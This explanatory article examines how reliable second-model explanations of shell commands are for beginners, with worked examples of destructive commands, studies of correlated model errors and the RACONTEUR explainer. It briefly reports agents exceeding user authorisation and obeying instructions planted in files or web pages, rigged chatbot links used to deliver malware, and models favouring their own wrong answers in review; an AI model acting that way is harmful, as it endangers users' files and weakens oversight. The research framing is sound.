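# Asking a second AI model whether a shell command is safe: how reliable the explanations are for beginners

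## Shell commands and the practice of asking a second model

A shell command is a line of text that tells a computer's operating system to run one or more programs. People type or paste it into a terminal, a window that takes text instead of clicks. Most of the people who did this used to be programmers and system administrators. Now chatbots answer everyday computer questions with shell commands, coding agents (AI programs that write software and operate the computer for a user) ask for permission to run them, and web pages include instructions to paste them in. Many of the people who receive these commands cannot understand them.

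One remedy is to copy the command into another AI model and ask what it does and whether it is safe to run. Claude Code for Marketers, a site for newcomers to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends doing this with ChatGPT. The second model is the *explainer*, and whatever suggested the command (a model, a person or a web page) is the *proposer*. A *beginner* is someone who cannot tell from the command itself whether an explanation of it is right, which can include a good programmer using an unfamiliar tool. The check can fail in two places. The explainer may get the command wrong, and the beginner may accept the wrong answer, which is called *over-trust*.

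### How a command is built

The shell is the program inside the terminal window that reads each line the user types and acts on it. Most Linux systems use bash, recent Macs use zsh, and Windows has PowerShell. The GNU bash manual page *What is a shell?* defines a shell as a macro processor that executes commands. "Macro processor" means that the shell replaces certain symbols in the line with longer text before it runs anything, so the program being run may receive something other than what the user typed.

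*NL2Bash* (2018), a collection of commands paired with English descriptions, divides a command into three components: the utility (the program to run), option flags that change how it behaves, and arguments, which are usually the things it works on. A typical clean-up command shows all three:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -delete`

- `find` is the program. It goes through a folder and every folder inside it.
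- `.` is the starting point. A single dot stands for the working directory, the folder in which the shell happens to be at that moment.
- `-name "*.tmp"` is a test. The asterisk stands for any run of characters, so every name that ends in ".tmp" passes. The quotation marks stop the shell from expanding the asterisk itself and hand the pattern to `find` intact.
- `-delete` is the action. It removes whatever passed the test.

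The order of the instructions matters because `find` works through them from left to right, as the manual page on the Arch Linux site explains. If the user leaves out the starting point, `find` uses the dot. A beginner would see the same four parts in `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"`, but the last two are swapped, so the deletion comes before the test. The manual from GNU, the free-software project that maintains `find`, warns that the program will then try to delete everything below the starting point.

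Ubuntu's *The Linux command line for beginners* introduces three more devices that often appear in commands found online. A vertical bar, called a pipe, feeds the output of one program into another: `ls ~ | wc -l` lists the home folder and passes the list to a program that counts lines. A greater-than sign sends output to a file, so `ls > output.txt` writes the list of files into output.txt instead of showing it on the screen. If that file already exists, the shell first erases its contents, whereas two greater-than signs would add the output to the end. Putting `sudo` in front of a command runs it with administrator rights, which allow it to change or delete any file on the system, whoever owns it. The computer asks for the user's password and by default remembers it for 15 minutes, so another `sudo` command in that time may run without asking.

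### Why mistakes cost more in a terminal

Many shell commands only print information and can do no damage. Those that change something give the user less protection than a graphical program does. Someone who drags the wrong folder to the trash can usually drag it back, but the standard deletion command, `rm`, doesn't use the trash. Ubuntu warns that `rm` deletes files irrevocably, and the `-delete` option also bypasses the trash. Recovery tools exist, but Pawsey's *Removing Files and Directories*, a lesson for interns at an Australian supercomputing centre, cautions that they may not work because the computer may already have reused the disk space.

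In *Deleting Files and Folders*, Gregg and Troccoli tell their Stanford students that on the university's own machines `rm` asks for confirmation before it removes a file, but that on most Linux systems it does not. A second model's explanation that `rm` will ask first could therefore be correct for one computer and wrong for another.

The shell also doesn't show in advance which files a command will affect. A stray space can change the result. `rm t*` deletes every file whose name starts with t, while `rm t *` deletes the file t and every other file in the folder. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so someone who has just emptied the wrong folder often sees only a new prompt, as they would if they had emptied the right one.

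Some shell commands can be previewed or made to ask for confirmation. GNU's manual suggests running `find` with `-print` first to list the matches, and adding `-delete` only once the list looks right. `rm -i` prompts before deleting each file. But the user has to choose these precautions before running the command, and a beginner generally doesn't know they exist.

### Three ways in which a command reaches a beginner

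The command may come from a chatbot. *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* (2026), an article on the Mac site The Eclectic Light Company, argues that chatbots rely on commands where a human adviser would suggest an app, and that they seldom explain the commands unless asked. Its example is a set of ChatGPT instructions for finding out whether a Mac had detected malware. All five procedures used the terminal, though the user could have done two of them by clicking, and none did what ChatGPT claimed. On one of the author's Macs, the command meant to check that Apple's malware definitions were current produced 6,528 lines with no dates or version numbers. These commands only read information, so the danger was that a user might draw the wrong conclusion from the output. This is one expert's reading of one exchange, so it illustrates a type of error but doesn't show how common it is.

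A chatbot can also propose something broader than the user wanted. A forum post, *Risks of applying ChatGPT & large language models to the Linux shell*, discusses the request "Make all files in the current directory read-only", which a tool called ShellGPT turned into `chmod -R a-w .`. The `-R` extends the change to every subfolder. The request was ambiguous, and the tool used the riskier interpretation without asking the user to clarify. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, assume that models will sometimes produce incorrect commands and that a person must therefore accept, reject or edit each one. Beginners will find it hard to do any of these.

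In this situation, the beginner can give the explainer the original request, the chatbot's reply and the command. An explainer that has the request could notice that `-R` affects more than the user may have meant, which it could not tell from the command alone. The command is unlikely to be malicious, so the main thing to look for is a mistake. However, what looks like a chatbot's advice may be an attacker's web page. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) describes a link to a ChatGPT conversation that someone had rigged to trick readers into running a disguised command.

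Before running a shell command, a coding agent typically asks its user for approval. This request is called the *permission prompt*. Coding agents began as tools for programmers, but the newsletter Understanding AI reports that other people now use them too, including the writer Matthew Yglesias, who uses one to analyse survey data.

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complains in a forum thread titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)* that the approval prompt doesn't explain what the command does. The user wants to see which programs would run, what each option means, the order of the steps, why the agent wants the command, and what success or failure would look like. Someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff acknowledges that the prompt shows only why the agent paused, and suggests keeping a separate chat open and pasting the command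 there. Some coding tools now include an explanation in the prompt.

That separate chat usually receives little more than the command, without the task, the working directory or the files that the agent has read. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical users, recommends asking the agent itself what it is doing and why. The agent has all of that context, but it also proposed the command, and if it has misunderstood the task, its explanation will probably rest on the same misunderstanding. A second model offers some independence but has less context.

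An agent's commands seldom have a hostile origin, but they can still be dangerous. The causes described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include the agent going beyond what the user authorised, misjudging how much a command will affect, and following instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. In the last case, the agent passes on the attacker's command as if it were its own.

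Web pages that tell beginners to paste a command are often legitimate. Anthropic's *Terminal guide for new users*, written for people who have never opened a terminal, tells Mac and Linux users to paste a line that downloads an installer script with `curl` and pipes it to `bash`, which runs it. The Windows version does the same with different programs. But a criminal's line can have the same form, and in the frauds known as ClickFix, attackers persuade victims to paste one as a supposed fix or check. The harmful part may be in the downloaded script, which neither the beginner nor a second model given only the line can read.

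Here the explainer gets the command and perhaps the page's description of its purpose. If the page is fraudulent, that description is part of the fraud, so the extra context can mislead. The command is also most likely to be hostile in this situation, because anyone who can put up a web page can write it. This ranking is an inference and isn't based on a count of cases. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes a warning that macOS shows to people who rarely use the terminal when they paste a command from somewhere like a website, chat agent or email app. Apple advises users not to continue unless they are certain what the command does and where it came from. An explainer can help with what the command does, but it may have little information about where the command came from unless the beginner provides it.

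### What a good answer contains

A beginner deciding whether to run a shell command needs to know four things: what it does, what it will affect on their machine, what it is for, and whether it can be undone. This division draws on existing practice. *RACONTEUR* (2024), which presents a command explainer for security analysts, separates a command's behaviour from its purpose. La Manno Lab's *Safety and Review*, a research group's guide to working with a coding agent, includes a checklist for confirming that the user understands the command and that its paths are correct and, for sensitive operations, that there is a backup and a way to undo the operation.

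The command `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete` deletes everything with a name ending in ".tmp" in the working directory and all the folders below it. An explainer can work that out from the command alone.

What the command will affect depends on the folder it is run from. In a folder of old downloads, it might remove three leftover files. Run from the top of the home folder, the same command would search all the user's files and could remove some that a program still needs. An accurate answer would say that the effect depends on the folder and explain how to check.

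The command is presumably meant to clear out temporary files. Working out a command's purpose often takes more context, however. *Exploring a Use Case of Artificial Intelligence Assistance with Understanding an Attack* (Wilson, 2025) describes a small trial that illustrates this. Wilson, a cybersecurity student, had recorded an intruder's commands on a decoy computer, and one of them searched for an obscure string of letters and digits. Asked about the string alone, ChatGPT more or less guessed. Its answers improved as Wilson told it that the string came from a decoy, then added the full command, then the command before it. After a pointed question, it connected the string to the data folder of the messaging program Telegram, which other sources confirmed. In another attempt, ChatGPT had given a different explanation and cited a paper that did not contain the string. Wilson caught this by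 looking up the paper and by knowing roughly what the intruder was after, but a beginner may not check the citation or have that background knowledge.

The command can't be undone without a backup. Human advice omits this too. No Longer Set's *Using AI to Explain Unfamiliar Command Lines from the Internet* gives ChatGPT a command found online that restores old versions of files in git, a version-control program. ChatGPT explained the command piece by piece and added a warning about overwriting that the original online answer had left out.

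### Wrong answers, incomplete answers and wrong verdicts

The earlier example, `ls > output.txt`, can do no harm when typed in an empty practice folder. A single greater-than sign replaces the contents of a file, so an explainer that says the command adds a list of files to the end of output.txt gives a *wrong answer*, meaning one that contains a false statement. An *incomplete answer* omits something that could change the decision to run the command. For example, an explainer might correctly say that the command saves a list of files in output.txt, but not mention that the shell will erase anything the file already holds. Leaving out that the list will be in alphabetical order would not make the answer incomplete.

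The *verdict* is the explainer's judgement that a command is safe, doubtful or dangerous, as distinct from its description of what the command does. An explainer that calls the line dangerous in the empty folder raises a *false alarm*, meaning that it presents a harmless command as dangerous. If it calls the same line safe in a folder where output.txt is somebody's only copy of a year's notes, it gives *false reassurance*, presenting a dangerous command as safe. NL2Bash left out commands with redirection for the related reason that they need to be interpreted in context.

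A model can be wrong about what a command does, about whether it is safe, or both. It might explain every part of the swapped `find` command correctly and still call it a safe way to tidy up, or misdescribe an option and still rightly advise against running the command. An incomplete answer can give false reassurance even if every sentence in it is true, which makes the problem hard for a beginner to notice.

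The two wrong verdicts also cause different harms. False reassurance can lose someone their files or let an attacker in. A false alarm wastes time and may stop a useful repair, and a user who gets many of them may start to ignore warnings. Researchers who test verdicts often report a *detection rate*, or recall, which is the share of dangerous commands that the explainer flags. An explainer that called every command dangerous would score 100 per cent, so the detection rate is of little use without the rate of false alarms.

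## What a command's text does not tell the explainer

An explainer can describe every word of a command correctly and still give false reassurance, because the command's effect depends partly on facts that its text doesn't contain. An explainer that is given only the command has to guess those facts or leave them out.

### Three commands that can delete too much

A chatbot might suggest `git clean -fdx` to someone whose software project has stopped working, because the command clears away leftovers from earlier attempts. Git keeps a history of the files a user has told it to track, and `git clean` deletes the others. An explainer is therefore right to say that the command removes untracked files.

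The three letters determine how far the deletion goes. According to Git's manual, the program by default won't run without `-f` or the preview option `-n`, and `-d` makes it delete untracked folders as well as untracked files. The letter `-x` causes accidents because it also deletes files on the project's ignore list, which Git normally leaves alone. The list typically covers files that the computer can rebuild, such as compiled programs, but also files that must stay private. Many projects keep passwords, access keys and settings in a file called `.env` and put it on the ignore list so that nobody publishes it by accident. Git therefore has no copy to restore if the command deletes it.

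Three versions of the command would treat a small project differently:

| Item in the project | `git clean -fd` | `git clean -fdX` | `git clean -fdx` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py`, tracked | kept | kept | kept |
| `notes.txt`, new and untracked | deleted | kept | deleted |
| `build/`, ignored, can be rebuilt | kept | deleted | deleted |
| `.env`, ignored, holds passwords | kept | deleted | deleted |

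Even the official wording can mislead. Git's manual suggests the `-X` option of `git clean` for rebuilding everything from scratch while keeping manually created files. But `-X` deletes `.env` because it is on the ignore list, even though people usually create that file by hand.

The matching preview, or dry run, is `git clean -ndx`, which lists what the real command would delete. The user has to keep the `d` and `x`, since `git clean -n` alone would leave `.env` off the list. The user also has to run the preview in the same folder as the real command, because Git starts cleaning from the current directory. The preview shows a whole folder as a single line, and a beginner has to recognise `.env` as something worth keeping.

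The second command, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, deletes different things depending on `$DIR`, a variable that the shell replaces with stored text. The `-r` deletes folders along with their contents, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. If DIR holds the address of a folder of old downloads, the command empties that folder, apart from hidden files. If DIR has no value, bash replaces it with nothing, and the command targets `/*`, which is every visible item at the top of the file system. This can happen when instructions define DIR on one line and delete on the next, and the beginner copies only the second line or runs the two in different windows.

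GNU `rm` refuses by default to delete `/` itself, but that safeguard doesn't help here because the shell turns the asterisk into a list of separate folders before `rm` starts, so `rm` never receives `/`. Without administrator rights, the command will fail on most system files, but it can still delete the user's own documents.

Running `echo "$DIR"` first prints the stored value, and an empty line is a warning that DIR is unset or empty. ShellCheck, a free program that looks for common mistakes in shell scripts, warns about this pattern and recommends `"${DIR:?}"/*`, which makes bash stop with an error if DIR is unset or empty. But ShellCheck checks only the text, so it can't detect that DIR holds the wrong folder. It also wouldn't flag `git clean -fdx`, which contains no coding mistake.

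The third command is the swapped one from earlier, `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"`. Its danger is visible in the text, but a word-by-word explanation can still miss it. Berny (2022), answering a mailing-list question about `find`, explains why the name test has no effect. `find` prints its matches only if the command specifies no other action. Because `-delete` is an action, `find` does nothing more with files that pass the test.

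explainshell, a website that matches each part of a command to a passage from a manual page, can show a beginner what `-delete` means. It doesn't judge whether this particular command has its parts in the wrong order. Reading the whole manual page may not be enough either. In De Smedt (2007), in *Re: find -delete .. Do What I Mean?*, a user who had just read it was still looking for the text on why order matters. Fifteen years later, Berny was trying to make the warning more prominent by putting it in bold near the start of the entry on `-delete`.

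The trial run with `-print` reveals the swapped order only if the user puts `-print` where `-delete` was. If the user moved it to the end, the trial would list only ".tmp" files and the command would look safe. GNU also advises adding `-depth` to the trial, because `-delete` turns that option on automatically. `-depth` disables `-prune`, which tells `find` to skip a folder, so a trial without `-depth` may not match the real run.

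### Finding the missing facts

The working directory is the easiest missing detail to supply. `pwd` prints its location and `ls` lists its visible contents, and neither changes anything. Someone answering a coding agent's permission prompt should get this information from the agent, because the agent's shell may be in a different folder from the user's own terminal. If the command begins with `cd`, which changes the folder, the rest of it will run in a different folder from the one reported.

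The names of the files can matter as much as the folder. `find . -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm` is meant to delete temporary files. `xargs` passes the names from `find` to `rm`, but it normally splits its input at spaces. If the folder contains a file called `old notes.tmp`, `rm` receives two names, `./old` and `notes.tmp`, and will delete any file called `old`, even though the search didn't match it. GNU's *Deleting Files* recommends using `-print0` with `xargs -0`, which separate the names with a character that can't occur in them.

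*QuoteBench* (2026) tests how well models write bash commands. It has 14 types of task, each with one harmless version and three hazardous ones. The operation is the same in every version, but the data in the hazardous ones contains characters such as quotation marks or leading dashes. An explainer that is given only the command can't tell which kind of data the command will run on. Running `ls` may show a filename with such characters, but a beginner could easily overlook it among thousands of files.

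Permissions partly determine whether a command works. On Linux and Macs, deleting a file generally requires permission to change the folder it is in, so marking the file read-only doesn't necessarily protect it. `rm` normally prompts before deleting a read-only file, but `-f` turns the prompt off. `ls -l` shows the permissions on the files in the current folder, and `ls -ld .` shows those on the folder itself. Neither helps much in predicting what a command run with `sudo` can do.

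The operating system and the shell can change what a familiar command does. In zsh, `rm *` normally prompts for confirmation, while bash runs it without asking. In GNU's version of `find`, `-delete` counts as true only if the deletion succeeded, but it always counts as true in CheriBSD, a relative of the system from which the Mac's `find` descends. Adding `-print` after `-delete` to list the deleted files could therefore also list files still on the disk there. *Bash bits find has a delete option*, a post on Raymii.org, notes that POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, doesn't specify `-delete`, so some systems may not have it.

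Running `man find` opens the manual page for the version of `find` installed on the user's computer, which usually matches that version better than explainshell's stored pages do. The manual page doesn't cover shortcuts set up on that machine, such as one that makes `rm` ask for confirmation, but running `type rm` shows whether `rm` has one.

The command `bash setup.sh` includes the script's name but not its contents, which could do almost anything. Installing a package may also run code that came with it. The user can paste the script's contents into the explainer, but a long script is harder to check than a single line and may download more code when it runs.

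Even a command that seems only to read information can run a program chosen by someone else. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software that operates coding agents, sets four conditions for treating git's status and log commands as read-only, partly because a project could otherwise use them to run its own program. Its general rule is that an agent may run a command without asking only if the agent's software interprets every character exactly as the shell will. The paper acknowledges that its own software does not meet this rule, which suggests that it is hard to work out a command's full effect from its text.

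A web address reveals even less, because whoever controls the server decides what it delivers. The server can send one script today and another tomorrow, or a harmless page to a browser and something else to `curl`. The user can save the script to a file, have the explainer check it, and then run that saved copy instead of downloading the script again, since the server could send a different one. Some publishers post a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher described, though that file could still be harmful.

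Backups and disposable environments limit the damage when these checks fail. A backup can restore a deleted `.env`, unless the user created the file after the last backup or the command also damaged the backup. It can't help if a script has sent a password to a stranger. A disposable environment, such as a virtual machine, lets the user try a command away from their real files, but the command may act differently on those files. Someone who tests `git clean -fdx` on a freshly downloaded copy of a project won't see it delete the ignored `.env`, because the download doesn't include that file.

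### NaSh: recording the effects and undoing them

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose NaSh, a shell that takes requests in ordinary language and has a model write the code. They assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and that requests will often be ambiguous. For example, "Delete all log files in the /logs directory" doesn't specify whether to include subfolders or hidden files, or which files count as logs. NaSh therefore focuses on helping the user see what happened and reverse it.

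NaSh would run each command in a sandbox, a controlled environment that limits what the code can reach. Existing sandboxes often use an overlay, which stores changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files alone. The changes are invisible to other programs until the user accepts them, after which they can't be undone. NaSh instead uses an "inverse overlay", which changes the real files at once and keeps the old versions in a separate layer. The user can keep working and still restore the old versions if a problem turns up much later. Accepting the changes discards the old versions, much like emptying a recycle bin.

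The stored versions also allow an effect summary, a list of the files and folders that a command added, deleted or altered. After `git clean -fdx`, the summary would list `.env` as deleted, and the user could restore that file without undoing the rest of the clean-up. The system would have a record of what the command changed, so the explainer would no longer have to predict it. A beginner would still have to read the list and realise that `.env` matters.

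NaSh would generate tests for scripts that people run repeatedly. One example in the paper is a script that deletes every file in a folder except those open in the text editor Vim. NaSh would analyse the script's branches and create temporary folders to test each one, for instance with one file open in Vim and another closed. The programs that a script calls are harder to analyse, so NaSh would use descriptions of their options and inputs, or random tests where no description exists.

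Undoing one command can also conflict with later ones. If a later command installed a package that depends on an earlier one, undoing only the earlier installation leaves the system inconsistent. NaSh also generally can't reverse messages sent to outside services. It would block network access unless the user allowed it, so a beginner installing software would again have to decide whether to give permission. Gyawali and colleagues describe NaSh's design but report no tests of it.

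### When two models make the same mistake

The usual argument for asking a second model is that two models are unlikely to fail on the same command. Suppose the proposer suggests a dangerous command with probability *p*, and the explainer misses a dangerous command with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, the proposer's mistakes are no harder for the explainer to catch than dangerous commands in general, and the chance that the proposer suggests a dangerous command and the explainer misses it is *p* × *q*.

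Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the proposer's commands are dangerous (*p*) and that the explainer misses 20 per cent of dangerous commands (*q*). Out of 1,000 commands, 50 will be dangerous and the explainer will miss 10 of them, or 1 per cent of the total. Now suppose that 30 of the 50 come from a misunderstanding that the explainer shares, and that it misses 24 of those and 2 of the other 20. It then misses 26 of this proposer's 50 dangerous commands, or 52 per cent, though it might still miss only 20 per cent on a general test. If it shared every misunderstanding and missed all 50, the check would be worthless.

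Models can share a mistake because they learned similar things or because they lack the same information. If neither model has been told that DIR is unset, choosing models from different companies doesn't help. Measurements of shared errors mostly concern similar learning and come from exam questions and programming tasks, so they can't be used to estimate *q* for shell commands.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated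 errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers.

Models may share errors partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this in a comparison of 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. They also measured how alike the models' writing was by testing how well their answers compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The choice of second model may therefore matter, but a beginner has no practical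 way to measure how much.

Programming tasks are closer to shell commands because the answer has to work when it runs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9 per cent of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what a problem allowed, the share rose to 71.8 per cent. An unset variable is also an unusual input, so a second model may help least with commands that cause damage by accident.

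Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 programs that AI agents had written from the same specification. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the wrong kind of circle, and an ambiguous passage in the specification caused other shared faults. Combining three programs by majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a beginner with one explainer has no majority vote to use.

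The evidence on models reviewing each other's work is more direct. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 errors. Both missed the other 65. If they had the same success rates but their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54. Two reviews by the Claude model caught only 64, so using a different model did help. The result is tentative because Song didn't manually check how the software matched findings to errors, and the pairing was among the best of several runs.

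Opening a new chat with the model that proposed the command may be a poor substitute for asking a different model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without saying which model had written them. Even in a fresh session, the models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that strong models with similar overall scores made different kinds of errors when checking work. For example, GPT-5.4 was often too strict on coding tasks but more permissive on research tasks.

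An explainer weaker than the model that wrote the command can make matters worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 failed solutions and broke 5 that worked. Codex fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failed solutions and broke 13 that worked. Claude was the stronger programmer in this test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pairing from that of ability. The reviewers also had to submit a final program, which may have encouraged needless changes. An explainer that made the same kind of mistake would lead a beginner to reject a sound command.

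When a better model proposes the command, its mistakes may also be harder for the explainer to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that answered questions with 15 that checked the answers. Weak models tended to make superficial errors, such as contradicting themselves, and the checkers rejected those more easily than the errors of stronger models.

Switching to another model helps less when a command's safety depends on its context. In Song's experiment, reviewer models from other developers caught 35 to 58 per cent of factual errors, depending on the model and the information it received, but only 9 to 31 per cent of errors that depended on the context in which the work would be used. For `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, giving the explainer the output of `echo "$DIR"` may help more than asking a third model.

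## Explanations checked against expert answers

More context helps only if the explainer understands the command. The most direct evidence comes from tests of *RACONTEUR*, a command explainer that Deng, Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group presented at a security conference in 2025. They compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the figures for general chatbots are out of date. Their method of judging explanations is still relevant because newer studies share some of its weaknesses.

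### An explainer trained on shell commands

Many companies use software that flags suspicious commands, and analysts then have to work out whether each one is part of an attack. Deng and colleagues show why this is hard with two similar-looking commands that both make bash open a connection to another computer. The harmless one checks that the other computer is running properly by looking for "ok" in its reply. The malicious one starts a shell and connects it to the other computer, which lets someone there control the machine that ran the command. An explanation that mentioned only the network connection would be accurate for both commands but would leave out the attack.

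RACONTEUR is a fine-tuned version of ChatGLM2-6B, an open model that works in Chinese and English. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. With 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), RACONTEUR is small enough to run on a company's own computers, so analysts don't need to send private commands to an outside service.

The examples came from a collection of 254,000 questions and answers about commands. Its malicious commands came from two libraries that security teams use to imitate attacks and from a program that generates remote-control commands. The harmless ones came from NL2Bash and a large archive of public code. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers using information that a model answering a beginner doesn't have, because each request included documentation for the command and whatever description the source gave of it, such as the name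 of the attack technique.

RACONTEUR also has a documentation retriever for unfamiliar commands. It cuts manuals into short passages, converts the command and each passage into lists of numbers, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the command's. RACONTEUR then reads those passages along with the question. During training, the researchers replaced program names with random strings in both the command and the documentation, so that the model had to use the text provided instead of what it had memorized. This matters when a company's private program has the same name as a public one.

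The retriever scored a related pair of command and passage higher than an unrelated pair about 98 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 86 per cent for four general-purpose models. But adding documentation hardly changed how closely RACONTEUR's explanations resembled the reference answers. The test used public commands, which the model may have known already, so it doesn't show whether documentation helps with unfamiliar ones, or whether a beginner would get a better answer by pasting in the manual page from their own machine.

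Deng and colleagues report that RACONTEUR could also explain some disguised commands, such as those encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They had no benchmark for disguised commands and left a fuller test to future work.

### Scores that reward the expected wording

Most of the results are word-overlap scores. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts the words an explanation shares with a reference answer. The table gives this score from 0 to 100, then the results of a second test. In that test, GPT-3.5-Turbo read the explanations and classified the commands as malicious or harmless.

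| Source of the explanations | Word overlap, malicious commands | Word overlap, harmless commands | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.7 | 54.3 | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.5 | 51.8 | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| ChatGLM2-6B, before fine-tuning | 42.5 | 50.5 | 47.1% | 66.7% |
| RACONTEUR | 68.9 | 69.3 | 79.2% | 81.8% |

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. Suppose the reference for `ls > output.txt` reads, "This command saves a list of files to output.txt and replaces anything the file already contains." An explanation that changed "replaces" to "keeps" would share 15 of the 16 words but be wrong about what a beginner most needs to know, which is that the old contents are lost. Another explanation, "The shell erases whatever output.txt held, then fills it with your file names," is correct but shares only three words with the reference.

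The reference answers also gave RACONTEUR an advantage. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written them in the same way as the training answers, so RACONTEUR had been trained on the style of the references. This advantage in wording remained even though none of the test commands appeared in the training set. Four computer science researchers inspected and corrected 200 of the references. On those, RACONTEUR scored 69.6, GPT-3.5-Turbo 62.1 and GPT-4 54.4. GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead over the stronger GPT-4 suggests that the corrected references still contained much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's wording.

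The classification test is closer to what a beginner would ask, which is whether a command is safe. GPT-3.5-Turbo missed about 40 of every 100 malicious commands when it read GPT-4's explanations and 21 when it read RACONTEUR's. The published figures imply that about half of the commands were malicious, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly flagged about 18 per cent of the harmless ones with GPT-4's explanations and 15 per cent with RACONTEUR's. RACONTEUR's explanations therefore led to fewer missed malicious commands without more false alarms.

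However, the classifier could make mistakes. GPT-4 might have correctly described a command that gives a stranger control of the machine without calling it an attack, and GPT-3.5-Turbo might then have missed the danger. RACONTEUR was trained to name the attack and suggest countermeasures, so some of the gap may come from clearer warnings rather than a better understanding of the commands. Clearer warnings could still make RACONTEUR more useful to a beginner, who may also miss the danger in a neutral description.

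The labels are also a problem. The harmless commands in the test set came from NL2Bash, and the malicious ones came from collections of attack commands. A command that deleted someone's only copy of a file by mistake would count as harmless. The detection rates therefore apply only to attacks, not to accidents such as the swapped `find` command.

Deng and colleagues also had 52 computer science students rate explanations. Of these students, 35 per cent had three years of shell experience or less. They all scored how well each explanation helped them understand the command and judge whether it was malicious, but they didn't decide whether to run it. To rate correctness, they compared the explanation with the reference answer, which a beginner wouldn't have.

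The students' ratings only partly agreed with the word-overlap scores. They gave RACONTEUR the highest marks for correctness on malicious commands, but put GPT-4 slightly ahead on harmless ones, where RACONTEUR had led by more than 17 points in word overlap. GPT-3.5-Turbo did relatively badly because its answers were often short. The students said detail, clear formatting and explicit warnings made an explanation good. Detail and clear formatting can also make a wrong explanation more persuasive.

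Working out a command's purpose was harder than describing its behaviour. The researchers tested whether each system could name the technique behind a malicious command, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. GPT-4's first choice was right 26.0 per cent of the time and RACONTEUR's 52.4 per cent. When naming the attacker's broader goal, such as stealing passwords, GPT-4 scored 55.5 per cent and RACONTEUR 75.0 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for beginners, who don't need the catalogue's name for an attack, but they suggest that an explainer could describe each step correctly and still misjudge why someone wrote the command.

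Other measures compare meanings instead of words. In *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, Wang, Topolovec and colleagues used one called BERTScore to compare five open models' explanations of malicious PowerShell scripts with those on VirusTotal, a website that collects the verdicts of more than 70 security companies. All five models scored between 82.5 and 84.5 per cent. The scores measure similarity, so a score of 84 per cent doesn't mean that 84 per cent of the explanations were right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture factual correctness, and plan to have experts check the explanations.

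Researchers have a better way to test the commands a model writes than the explanations it gives, because an explanation can't be run. Westenfelder and colleagues run the model's command and the reference command, then have a model compare the outputs. The nearest equivalent for an explanation would be to have someone predict from it which files a command will change, then run the command in a disposable environment and check the prediction.

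### What explanations leave out

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had identified everything harmful in a script. They asked each model to mark and explain the malicious parts, then deleted those parts and submitted the remainder to VirusTotal. On average, 40.3 per cent of the security companies had flagged the original scripts. The deletions lowered this by 23 to 28 percentage points, so the models had evidently found much of the harmful code.

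The models seldom found all of the harmful code. After the lines a model had marked were deleted, the share of scripts that no company on VirusTotal flagged any more ranged from 13.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 26.2 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. VirusTotal isn't always right, and a company may have flagged harmless code that remained. On the other hand, GPT-OSS-20B marked 29.4 per cent of the lines, twice as many as Llama 3.3, so it may have caught some harmful code by luck.

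The models had more trouble with long scripts and with scripts whose harmful part came near the end. This matters for a beginner who saves an installer script and pastes the whole file into the explainer. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting long scripts into sections but haven't tested it.

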